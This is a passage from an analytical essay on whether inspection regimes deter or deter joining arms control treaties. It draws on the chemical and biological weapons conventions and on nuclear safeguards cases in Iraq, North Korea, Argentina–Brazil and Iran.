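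The biological convention also opened in a different period, the Cold War, when governments expected less from treaties with worldwide membership. France stayed out until 1984, objecting that the treaty had no verification. China joined the same year, but complained in its accession statement (recorded in the US government's depositary status list) that the treaty lacked "concrete and effective measures for supervision and verification". The absence of inspectors therefore seems to have discouraged at least one major power from joining.

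Diplomatic effort also affects membership, and even a little can bring states in. The OPCW has had staff to recruit and help members since 1997, while the biological convention had no permanent staff until a three-person unit began work in 2007. According to a United Nations report, in 2024 the United States, working with UNODA and the European Union, approached the governments of Chad, Comoros, Kiribati, Micronesia and Tuvalu. All five had stayed out for decades, and all but Chad had joined by May 2025.

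As with the Additional Protocol, inspection places almost no burden on many members of the chemical convention. Fewer than half the parties have any industrial plant that inspectors would visit, so the size of the membership is weak evidence of whether a state with military secrets would join.

The most serious problem is that counting from the date a treaty opens for signature leaves out the time it took to negotiate. Governments at first discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately, and the United States renounced its own the following year. Most armies thought biological weapons were of little use, so they could accept a ban that nobody would check. Chemical weapons were a proven part of several arsenals, and the Western powers insisted on inspections. When Mexico signed the biological convention, it called it "only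 a first step" towards a ban on both, and the treaty banning chemical weapons took two more decades.

Inspection may therefore have delayed the chemical ban by many years without keeping many states out once negotiators had settled the terms. It can't explain the whole delay, since some governments wanted to keep the weapons. The United States began producing new chemical munitions in 1987, during the talks.

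Among the states outside the chemical convention, North Korea best fits the theory that inspection keeps states out. It joined the biological convention in 1987 but has never signed the chemical one, and it is widely believed to have a large chemical stockpile. This looks like fear of inspection, but a government that intended to keep its chemical weapons might refuse any ban that others took seriously, even one without inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, Israel signed the chemical convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, and Egypt and South Sudan have never signed. Israel has not signed the biological convention either, which has no inspections, so inspections can't be its only objection. Egypt has long linked its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons.

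The order in which a single state joins the two conventions can reveal little about its reasons, as Palestine's case shows. Palestine joined the biological convention in January 2018, just after withdrawing its application to join the chemical one, as Arms Control Law's *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* (2018) recounts. It joined the chemical convention that May, although its earlier withdrawal might have suggested that inspections had deterred it.

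### How governments and industry came to accept inspectors

In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the chemical weapons convention in Geneva. It would have let inspectors enter almost any government site at short notice, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a licence to spy. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. The Americans then began to worry about their own secrets, as they did in the talks on intermediate-range missiles that summer. In 1991 they formally gave up the demand for unrestricted access.

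British officials had meanwhile rehearsed challenge inspections at their own military bases, including some of the most secret. They found that a host could usually protect its secrets and still convince the inspectors that it had no chemical weapons there. The resulting rules are the best-known example of managed access. The host may put away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit the inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way.

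The negotiators also gave the host time to prepare. The host learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country, and may then wait up to 108 hours before letting it into the site. A state that is cheating could use those five days to remove a few shells or clean a laboratory, but would struggle to dismantle a factory. The inspectors watch the exits for much of that time and can search departing vehicles.

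#### Trial inspections and commercial secrets

Chemical companies worried instead that an inspector might learn the temperature or catalyst that made one firm's process cheaper than another's. From 1988, more than a dozen governments tried out inspections at their own chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiators. In 1989, officials and company representatives from many countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty.

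The trials helped to separate what inspectors needed to know from what companies wanted to hide. An inspector checking a pesticide plant needs to know whether it contains a listed chemical and whether the quantities match the declaration, but usually doesn't need the recipe. The OPCW's equipment for analysing samples can therefore run in a restricted mode, a simple information barrier that compares a sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only matches. The convention also has an annex on confidentiality, and inspectors must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the organisation.

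Chemical companies had strong reasons to want the treaty. Iraq had made mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s partly with chemicals bought from Western firms, which had embarrassed the industry. Large producers were already used to safety and environmental inspections. They also expected to lose business if their own government didn't join. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented American firms, warned that the United States could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales. The industry's support shows that companies could tolerate inspections, but partly because staying outside the treaty could have cost them so much in sales.

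#### The American conditions of 1997

The US Senate approved the chemical convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. To win over doubtful senators, the Clinton administration accepted 28 conditions. One bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Another requires a search warrant when a site's owner does not consent to inspection, and for a challenge inspection the government must show probable cause. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

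These conditions reduced the risk of exposure but also weakened the evidence. If American technicians analyse every disputed sample at home, other governments have less reason to accept the result, and they can claim the same privilege. The president's right to refuse an inspection conflicts with the treaty, which gives no government a veto over challenge inspections, though nobody has tested that right so far.

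The treaty's opponents in the Senate warned that inspections could expose secrets and still miss violations. Three former defence secretaries testified against the treaty shortly before the vote, and several opponents argued that rogue states would stay out or cheat. Some opponents would probably have voted against it whatever the inspection rules said. But the conditions on samples, warrants and leaks won over some senators, so the concern about exposure was not merely an excuse.

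### Why the biological protocol collapsed

Members of the biological convention spent more than six years trying to add similar verification measures. From 1995 the Ad Hoc Group negotiated a protocol, and in 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text. Members would have declared their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. An international staff would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

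In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said redrafting could not save it. That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that no other country supported the proposal, but that members failed to agree on any verification measures when they met again in November 2002. The Americans had given four main reasons for rejecting the text, some stronger than others.

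Commercial secrets were a more serious concern than in the chemical industry, because a competitor who obtained a few cells of a company's production strain might be able to grow more. American drug companies lobbied hard against random visits. But Tóth's text largely met this objection by letting the host decide what visitors could see on a routine visit. British trials at biotechnology plants had also suggested that companies could protect their secrets, and European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept the text. The companies' concern was legitimate, but by 2001 it was more a reason to adjust the rules on visits than to abandon the visits.

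Biodefence probably mattered more to the US government. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test a vaccine. Officials said this work was defensive. Inspectors could have revealed gaps in American defences and asked why the treaty allowed such research. Secrecy protected the United States from both risks but deprived other treaty members of reassurance.

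The best technical argument against the protocol was that inspectors might not detect a weapons programme. A vaccine plant can use the same fermenters as a weapons plant, and someone with a small vial of bacteria can grow a dangerous quantity within days or weeks and then clean the equipment, so there may be no stockpile to find. This is why Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in their "dead zone". Poor detection alone would only make inspections useless, but it became a reason to refuse them when combined with the danger to commercial and military secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would at least make it harder to hide a weapons programme on the Soviet scale.

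The fourth reason was export controls. Iran and several other members wanted the protocol to weaken the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate limits on sales of sensitive equipment and materials. The United States wanted to keep these limits. This dispute had nothing to do with exposing secrets and would have continued even if nobody had proposed visits. It was probably not enough to make the protocol fail by itself, since negotiators had found a compromise on similar questions in the chemical convention.

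The episode supports Coe and Vaynman's claim better than the membership figures do. The visits were too weak to satisfy people who wanted proof and too revealing for those with something to protect. The United States also had little to lose by refusing, since it faced no trade penalties and its own industry opposed the deal. American opposition may have let other governments keep their own doubts private. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since written that it "regretted" the outcome, but saying so carried no risk once the talks had failed.

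### Compliance under the two conventions

#### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union was one of the biological convention's three depositaries, the governments that hold the official documents. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it was building a secret organisation, Biopreparat, to develop biological weapons behind a civilian front. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It is the largest known violation of any arms control agreement, and it lasted until about the end of the Soviet Union.

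In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found its account plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention gave other members no right to visit the city. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not interview families and map where the victims had been until 1992 and 1993. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

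Two defectors gave Western governments most of what they knew about Biopreparat. After the first, Vladimir Pasechnik, escaped in 1989, American and British officials pressed Moscow privately and in January 1991 visited four of its institutes. The Soviets had cleaned up and kept them out of some rooms, but the officials still saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including a chamber for testing explosives. Inspectors with poor access can therefore find useful evidence, at least when they already know what to look for. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to further visits, but it never opened its military biological laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years.

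Soviet officials made a return visit to the United States in December 1991. One of them was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved to America the next year and took the name Ken Alibek. He later wrote that he had assumed the Americans also had a secret programme until the state of their old weapons sites convinced him that they did not. His superiors still wanted a report that the programme existed. Alibek's memoir is a defector's explanation of his choice, so it calls for some caution. If it is accurate, a single visit changed a well-informed official's mind but did not change what his government was prepared to say.

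Nobody can know whether routine inspections would have prevented the programme. The Soviet government might have refused to join a treaty that required them, or it might have built smaller plants. If it had joined, it would have had to hide Biopreparat from inspectors with a legal right to ask questions.

#### Chemical stockpiles

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of it Russian and American. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of all of it. The final deadline was 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Cost and local opposition to the incinerators caused the delays, and the inspectors could confirm that neither government was using the extra time to rebuild its stockpile.

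In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly stated that they had no chemical weapons. In 1997, after joining the convention, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, which it had destroyed by 2009. South Korea also declared weapons, and the OPCW has kept its promise to refer to the country only as "a State Party". Both governments seem to have found it safer to declare their weapons to inspectors who would keep the details confidential than to hide them.

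This success has limits. Before the treaty existed, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, so inspectors were largely confirming a decision already made. Inspectors also watched the destruction only of what states declared. Russia never declared Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. In 2018 Russian agents used one to try to kill a former spy in Salisbury, England, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from exposure to it.

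#### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, three weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It had denied for years that it had chemical weapons. It gave them up because the United States was threatening to attack, not because it trusted other states or freely chose to accept inspection. Under a plan agreed by the United States and Russia, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them all out of the country by June 2014.

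Syria's declaration was incomplete. A special OPCW team kept returning to ask about the gaps and found traces of nerve agents at a military research site where Syria had declared none. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration, and each change raised new questions. Meanwhile, its forces dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 they used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators attributed these attacks to the Syrian government.

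The inspectors had thus destroyed most of a large arsenal and noticed within about a year that something was missing, whereas the Soviet biological programme ran for almost two decades. This comparison favours the treaty with inspections, although a nerve agent is easier to find than a freezer of bacteria, and Syria was a weak state in a civil war while the Soviet Union was a closed superpower. The failure in Syria was in the response. Russia blocked the renewal of the joint UN–OPCW investigation in 2017, and OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. In the terms of the inspection games, Syria faced a high chance of detection but only a small loss from being caught.

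Gamberini, in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, argues that an inspectorate needs some trust to be effective, because members must accept its findings as legitimate. Russia spread conflicting stories about Salisbury, attacked the OPCW's work in Syria and tried to break into its computers. Her examples show that a determined government can cast doubt on good evidence, but not quite that verification needs trust between the parties, since she also observes that New START ran fairly smoothly in the same years. Russia had an interest in preserving that treaty, whereas the OPCW's findings threatened an ally.

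The fall of the Syrian government in December 2024 did more for the country's openness than eleven years of requests. The new government invited the inspectors back. In October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions that August and the restoration of Syria's rights, but added that much remained to be done.

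### The challenge inspection nobody has asked for

No member of the chemical convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, although the rules make one hard to block. Such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An inspection under the test ban treaty, by contrast, needs a council's approval.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If the host uses its five days to hide the evidence, the inspection will produce a clean report for a state that is cheating. The host may also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's sensitive bases. Governments can use easier methods instead, such as asking questions privately or requesting an investigation of a suspected attack. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm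 which chemical had been used, but did not ask it to inspect any laboratory in Russia.

The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the treaty, so the absence of challenge inspections is unlikely to mean that the threat of them has deterred every violation. Suppose there have been ten serious suspicions since 1997 and each had a 20 per cent chance of leading to a challenge inspection. The chance that none did would be only 11 per cent. States' willingness to request an inspection is therefore probably below 20 per cent.

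The right to demand a challenge inspection cannot deter much on its own if governments rarely use it. In the earlier example, a state would comply only if its chance of being caught was at least 25 per cent. Suppose another government suspects half of all violations, and inspectors would find proof in 60 per cent of the cases they examined. Challenge inspections could then deter the state only if suspicious governments demanded them at least 83 per cent of the time. If they demanded them 10 per cent of the time, the chance of being caught would be 3 per cent.

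The right to request a challenge inspection probably still has some effect, because a government that wants to cheat has to plan for another state using it. It cannot safely keep a large factory or depot that would take weeks to empty, so it has to keep its operation small enough to move, which limits the military value of cheating. Detecting these smaller operations depends on routine inspections and foreign intelligence.

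### Both treaties at the end of 2026

Neither treaty has lost members over these violations. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention when the OPCW's annual conference opened on 23 November 2026. Britain told the OPCW's executive council in October that Russia had repeatedly used Novichok, had very probably poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another toxin in 2024, and was systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia remains a full member. Albertson warns that the agreements on chemical and biological weapons will be the next to disappear unless supporters of arms control change course quickly. States staying in a treaty they no longer expect each other to keep may be a greater danger than states withdrawing.

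Members of the biological convention have been discussing verification again. In December 2022, a review conference set up a working group on subjects including compliance, verification, transparency and advances in science, according to the American statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group must report to the next review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made some progress in August 2026 on a body to follow scientific developments, but had only five negotiating days left to finish its report. Members were still deeply divided over transfer controls, a dispute much like the one over exports in 2001.

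The list of things to verify is also getting longer. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks that AI makes worse. A broader treaty might be more useful, but it would give inspectors reasons to visit more farms, companies and laboratories that have secrets to protect.

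In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead development of an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, as Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors* also reports. He did not say who would run the system or what information it would receive. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and published genetic sequences for signs of a weapons programme without sending anyone into a laboratory, which would avoid some of the exposure that American officials feared in 2001.

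It would help less with doubtful detection. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme would not publish its sequences, and its orders for fermenters might look like those of a vaccine company. Software trained on open records would probably raise many false alarms, and somebody would have to visit the suspected plants to resolve them. If the system also used confidential company or medical records, Vaynman's doubts about proving the limits of AI tools would apply. Governments that already suspect the United States of spying would find an American system especially hard to accept. They would need a way to check the software and its data before treating its warnings as evidence.

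## Nuclear safeguards and the inspection of suspected states

Industrial countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had to give up nuclear weapons and open all their civilian nuclear material to IAEA inspectors. The five states that kept their bombs did not have to accept these inspections.

### Industrial secrets and the treaty of 1968

West Germany, Japan, Italy and several smaller countries complained that international inspection would hurt them commercially. They were developing reactors, fuel plants and enrichment machinery in competition with American and British firms that would not be inspected. They feared that an inspector might pass manufacturing methods to a rival company or to the Soviet Union. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already inspected West Germany and its partners in the Community, and they saw no need for a second set of inspectors.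 The dispute was serious enough that the American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967 left the article on inspection blank.

In December 1967 President Johnson offered to accept IAEA safeguards on American civilian plants, and Britain followed within days. The offer was meant to expose American companies to the same risk as German ones. It proved very little about American weapons, since the United States could legally build bombs outside the inspected plants. The treaty's preamble also endorsed an approach promoted by engineers at Karlsruhe in West Germany, who wanted to track nuclear material by measuring it at certain "strategic points" so that inspectors would not need access to the rest of the plant. The treaty also allowed groups of states to negotiate safeguards jointly, so Euratom could keep its inspectors while the IAEA checked their work.

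Mayhew and colleagues recount that once the treaty was in force, the IAEA's board set up a special committee to write a standard safeguards agreement. The text, finished in 1971, is much narrower than the agency's statute, which provides for access "at all times to all places". On routine visits, inspectors may go only to the strategic points. A government can turn down individual inspectors and require the rest to study sensitive drawings on its own premises. It can also draw a boundary around a secret process, so that inspectors measure only what goes in and comes out.

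The agreement even limits the inspectors' time. For a large plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the number of kilograms the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. The limit therefore rises more slowly than the amount of plutonium. A plant with 400 kilograms can receive at most 600 inspector-days, and one with 1,600 kilograms at most 1,200.

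West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, five weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Nobody had yet written the inspection rules, so the change of government explains the signature better than the concessions do. But West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg waited for Euratom to agree terms with the IAEA in 1973 before ratifying together in May 1975. Japan signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976, once it was assured of terms as good as Euratom's. Concern about espionage was one cause of the delay, but some politicians in both West Germany and Japan also resented the treaty's inequality or wanted to keep open the option of a bomb.

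The fear of exposure probably delayed the treaty by several years and certainly shaped how inspectors work, but it did not keep any of these countries out permanently. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict this outcome for secrets that were mostly commercial, since negotiators could protect them by rearranging the inspections. The drawback was that inspectors concentrated on the material and buildings that governments chose to declare.

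### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq was an early member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, and the government was building enrichment plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract bomb material from the fuel that the inspectors were checking, but the Gulf War stopped it.

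The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Security Council would keep sanctions in place until Iraq complied. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with everything else. Iraq's first declarations left out its nuclear weapons work and its entire biological programme. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to drive off inspectors who were chasing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons and kept few records, which left little proof that the weapons were gone.

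UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its inspectors also traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a huge collection of documents. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of the hidden programmes to this chance defection, but the July admission shows that inspectors had already uncovered part of the secret by tracing imports. Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons in 1991, which turned out to be nearly true.

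#### Palaces and bodyguards

While UNSCOM was inspecting Iraq, the United States was supporting coup plots and opposition groups against Saddam. Inspectors who learned where he slept and who guarded him were a danger to him whether or not Iraq had any weapons to find. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The infiltration is well documented. In January 1999 American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. The evidence for coordination with plotters comes mainly from press reports and former inspectors.

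Coe and Vaynman report that almost every obstructed visit in Iraq involved places like Saddam's palaces and the sites of the Special Security Organization. The palaces were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its officers about the weapons would also learn about his security. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

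In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, persuaded Saddam to open eight presidential sites to inspectors as long as diplomats went with them. They toured the sites that spring and found no weapons. Cooperation broke down again in August. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the Special Security Organization and the barracks of Saddam's guards. Nobody has shown publicly how much the inspectors' information contributed to the choice of targets, but that choice must have confirmed Saddam's fears.

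After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and found no stockpiles. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had therefore met the central demand to disarm, but it had not accounted honestly for what it once had. It had also built missiles that flew somewhat farther than allowed, and UN inspectors were still destroying these in the week of the invasion.

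Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be worried about his own security. Under Bayes' rule, that second motive would make obstruction much weaker evidence of weapons. Suppose an official thought it 70 per cent likely that Iraq had weapons, and that an armed Iraq would block a palace visit 95 per cent of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would block the visit only 10 per cent of the time, a blocked visit raises the official's estimate to 96 per cent. If a disarmed Iraq would block it 80 per cent of the time to protect its ruler, the estimate rises only to 73 per cent.

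#### A bluff towards Iran?

The Iraq Survey Group offered another explanation, that Saddam deliberately left some doubt about his weapons to frighten Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. Saddam gave this theory some support in 2004 when, as a prisoner, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he refused inspectors.

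The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues in *Saddam Versus the Inspectors* (2018) that the regime's concern for its own security explains Iraq's obstruction better than bluffing does, and Coe and Vaynman build on his evidence. Iraq insisted throughout that it had no forbidden weapons, which would have undermined a bluff. A government that wanted to create doubt would also have had reason to obstruct visits to ordinary factories and depots, but the obstruction centred on palaces and bodyguards. This is good but not conclusive evidence for Koblentz's view, because the bodyguards' organisation had also hidden weapons documents and so would have had something to conceal under either explanation.

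The two explanations also overlap, since both involve a fear of exposure. Saddam told the FBI that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to inflict the most damage on Iraq. His testimony deserves some suspicion because, as a prisoner, he had reasons to present himself as Iran's opponent. Still, under both explanations, a disarmed state believed that proving its innocence would be dangerous.

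#### Whether safer inspections would have prevented the war

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. Their claim about inspection is more convincing than their claim about war. Iraq let inspectors back in as an invasion force gathered in late 2002, and opened palaces to them at short notice. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded.

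Washington had also made compliance less attractive. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam therefore had good reason to expect no reward for complying, though a deal in Coe and Vaynman's model depends on one. Coe and Vaynman respond to doubts about whether inspectors could ever have proved Iraq's innocence by noting that the Iraq Survey Group reached a firm conclusion at modest cost. But that team worked in an occupied country and could question captured officials who no longer had to fear Saddam. Few governments would give inspectors that kind of access while still in power. Iraq is strong evidence that a state may resist inspection when it has no weapons to hide, but much weaker evidence that this resistance caused the war.

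### North Korea: a cheat that left

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples to check this. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at roughly 5 per cent a year. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

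The IAEA could not tell whether North Korea's missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste, and showed its board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea answered that the sites were military and that the agency was serving the United States. On 12 March North Korea became the first state to give notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

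North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year it unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made earlier. In October 1994 the United States agreed to supply fuel oil and arrange for two power reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium plants. The deal put off the disputed inspections for years, but the IAEA could confirm the freeze until North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

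The inspectors had done very well to catch North Korea, a closed state, in a lie within months of their first visit. But North Korea found that it could still keep the plutonium. Exposing the lie had not restrained it, though paying it later did for eight years. Its departure from the treaty does not show that weaker inspections would have worked better, since they would have kept North Korea in as a member that was secretly breaking the rules.

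### Argentina and Brazil: inspection between rivals

Argentina and Brazil offer the best support for the idea that mutual inspection builds trust. In the 1970s both countries had military governments, refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and were developing nuclear technology that could have led to a bomb. Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil's navy secretly developed centrifuges. Since 1991 each country's inspectors have checked the other's plants through a joint body, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

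| Years | Relations between the two governments | Nuclear openness |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | They settle a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river | Agreement to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy |
| 1982 | Brazil represents Argentina's interests in London during the Falklands War | No inspections |
| 1983–85 | Civilian presidents replace military rulers in both countries | Argentina reveals its enrichment plant; the presidents set up a joint nuclear working group |
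| 1987–88 | They begin to integrate their economies | The presidents visit each other's enrichment plants |
| 1990–91 | They found the Mercosur trade bloc with two neighbours | Joint accounting of nuclear material; ABACC |
| 1994 | Trade grows quickly | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in both countries |

Argentina and Brazil began to reconcile more than a decade before Argentine inspectors gained the right to enter Brazilian nuclear plants. By then the two countries had settled their main territorial dispute, ended military rule and started planning a common market, so formal inspection can't have caused any of these changes.

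Openness without a treaty may have done more to build trust. In 1987 President José Sarney of Brazil told President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina about Brazil's success with enrichment before announcing it publicly, and Alfonsín took him to see Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Although a presidential tour verifies almost nothing, such visits could reassure each side, because a government planning to threaten its neighbour would have been reluctant to show off the plant it meant to use. They also made the later inspections easier to accept, because each side had already seen the other's most sensitive building.

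The inspectors added a way to keep the arrangement going after Sarney and Alfonsín had left office. It has lasted through economic crises and many changes of government, and neither country has accused the other of breaking it. We would expect this record if inspection had deepened trust, but also if the two countries no longer had any reason to cheat. A fair test would compare them with a pair of rivals that made peace in much the same way but never inspected each other.

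The trust between Argentina and Brazil has also had limits. Brazil still hides its centrifuges behind panels, and neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, agreed to treat ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, as a temporary substitute for the protocol in sales of enrichment technology. Other governments had still wanted wider IAEA access, because Argentina's trust in Brazil gives them little information about either country.

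### Iran since 2015

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept inspections much wider than ordinary safeguards. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plant at Natanz every day, instruments measured the level of enrichment continuously, and cameras monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally. If it refused to open a suspicious site, a commission with a Western majority could tell it to grant access, and the whole process could last no more than 24 days. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

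For more than two years the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small and brief excesses of heavy water. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire, that it did not cover missiles, and that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. The reports helped persuade the European governments to stay. This fits Krass's view that clean reports mainly reassure those willing to be reassured, although Trump's objection to the expiry dates would have applied even if he had believed every report.

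Iran kept within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the 2015 agreement had required, and the IAEA (2025) says it can never fill the resulting gap in its record of how many centrifuges Iran has made. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), and inspectors had verified nearly all of it.

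On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification* notes that before the war the agency had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Together, the strikes hit seven declared facilities containing safeguarded nuclear material.

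#### Whether inspection helped the bombers

Iranian officials and media have accused the IAEA of helping their enemies. Mehr News' *گروسی* (2026), for example, alleges that the agency leaked confidential information to Israel, but offers no evidence. However, safeguards do require Iran to declare where its nuclear plants are and what they contain, and the IAEA's reports to its member governments gave the amounts and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. This information would have been useful to anyone planning an attack.

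It is much harder to say how much difference it made. Western governments had found the buried plant at Fordow through their own intelligence before Iran declared it in 2009, and in 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that inspectors were due to make their first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They have never seen it, and the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is. Iran says that this plant was attacked too, which would mean that the attackers found it without any inspector having visited.

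The Israeli and American strikes on Iran have weakened the case for accepting inspection, whatever the source of the targets. Iran was no longer keeping its bargain, since it had closed much of its programme to inspectors by 2025, but the strikes hit plants that inspectors were still visiting. Israel had never been a party to the 2015 agreement, and an international inspectorate that promises to protect what it learns still can't guarantee how governments outside an agreement will behave.

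#### Access at the end of 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran for their safety in June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and in November the IAEA (2025) announced that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The next day the IAEA's board demanded fuller information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

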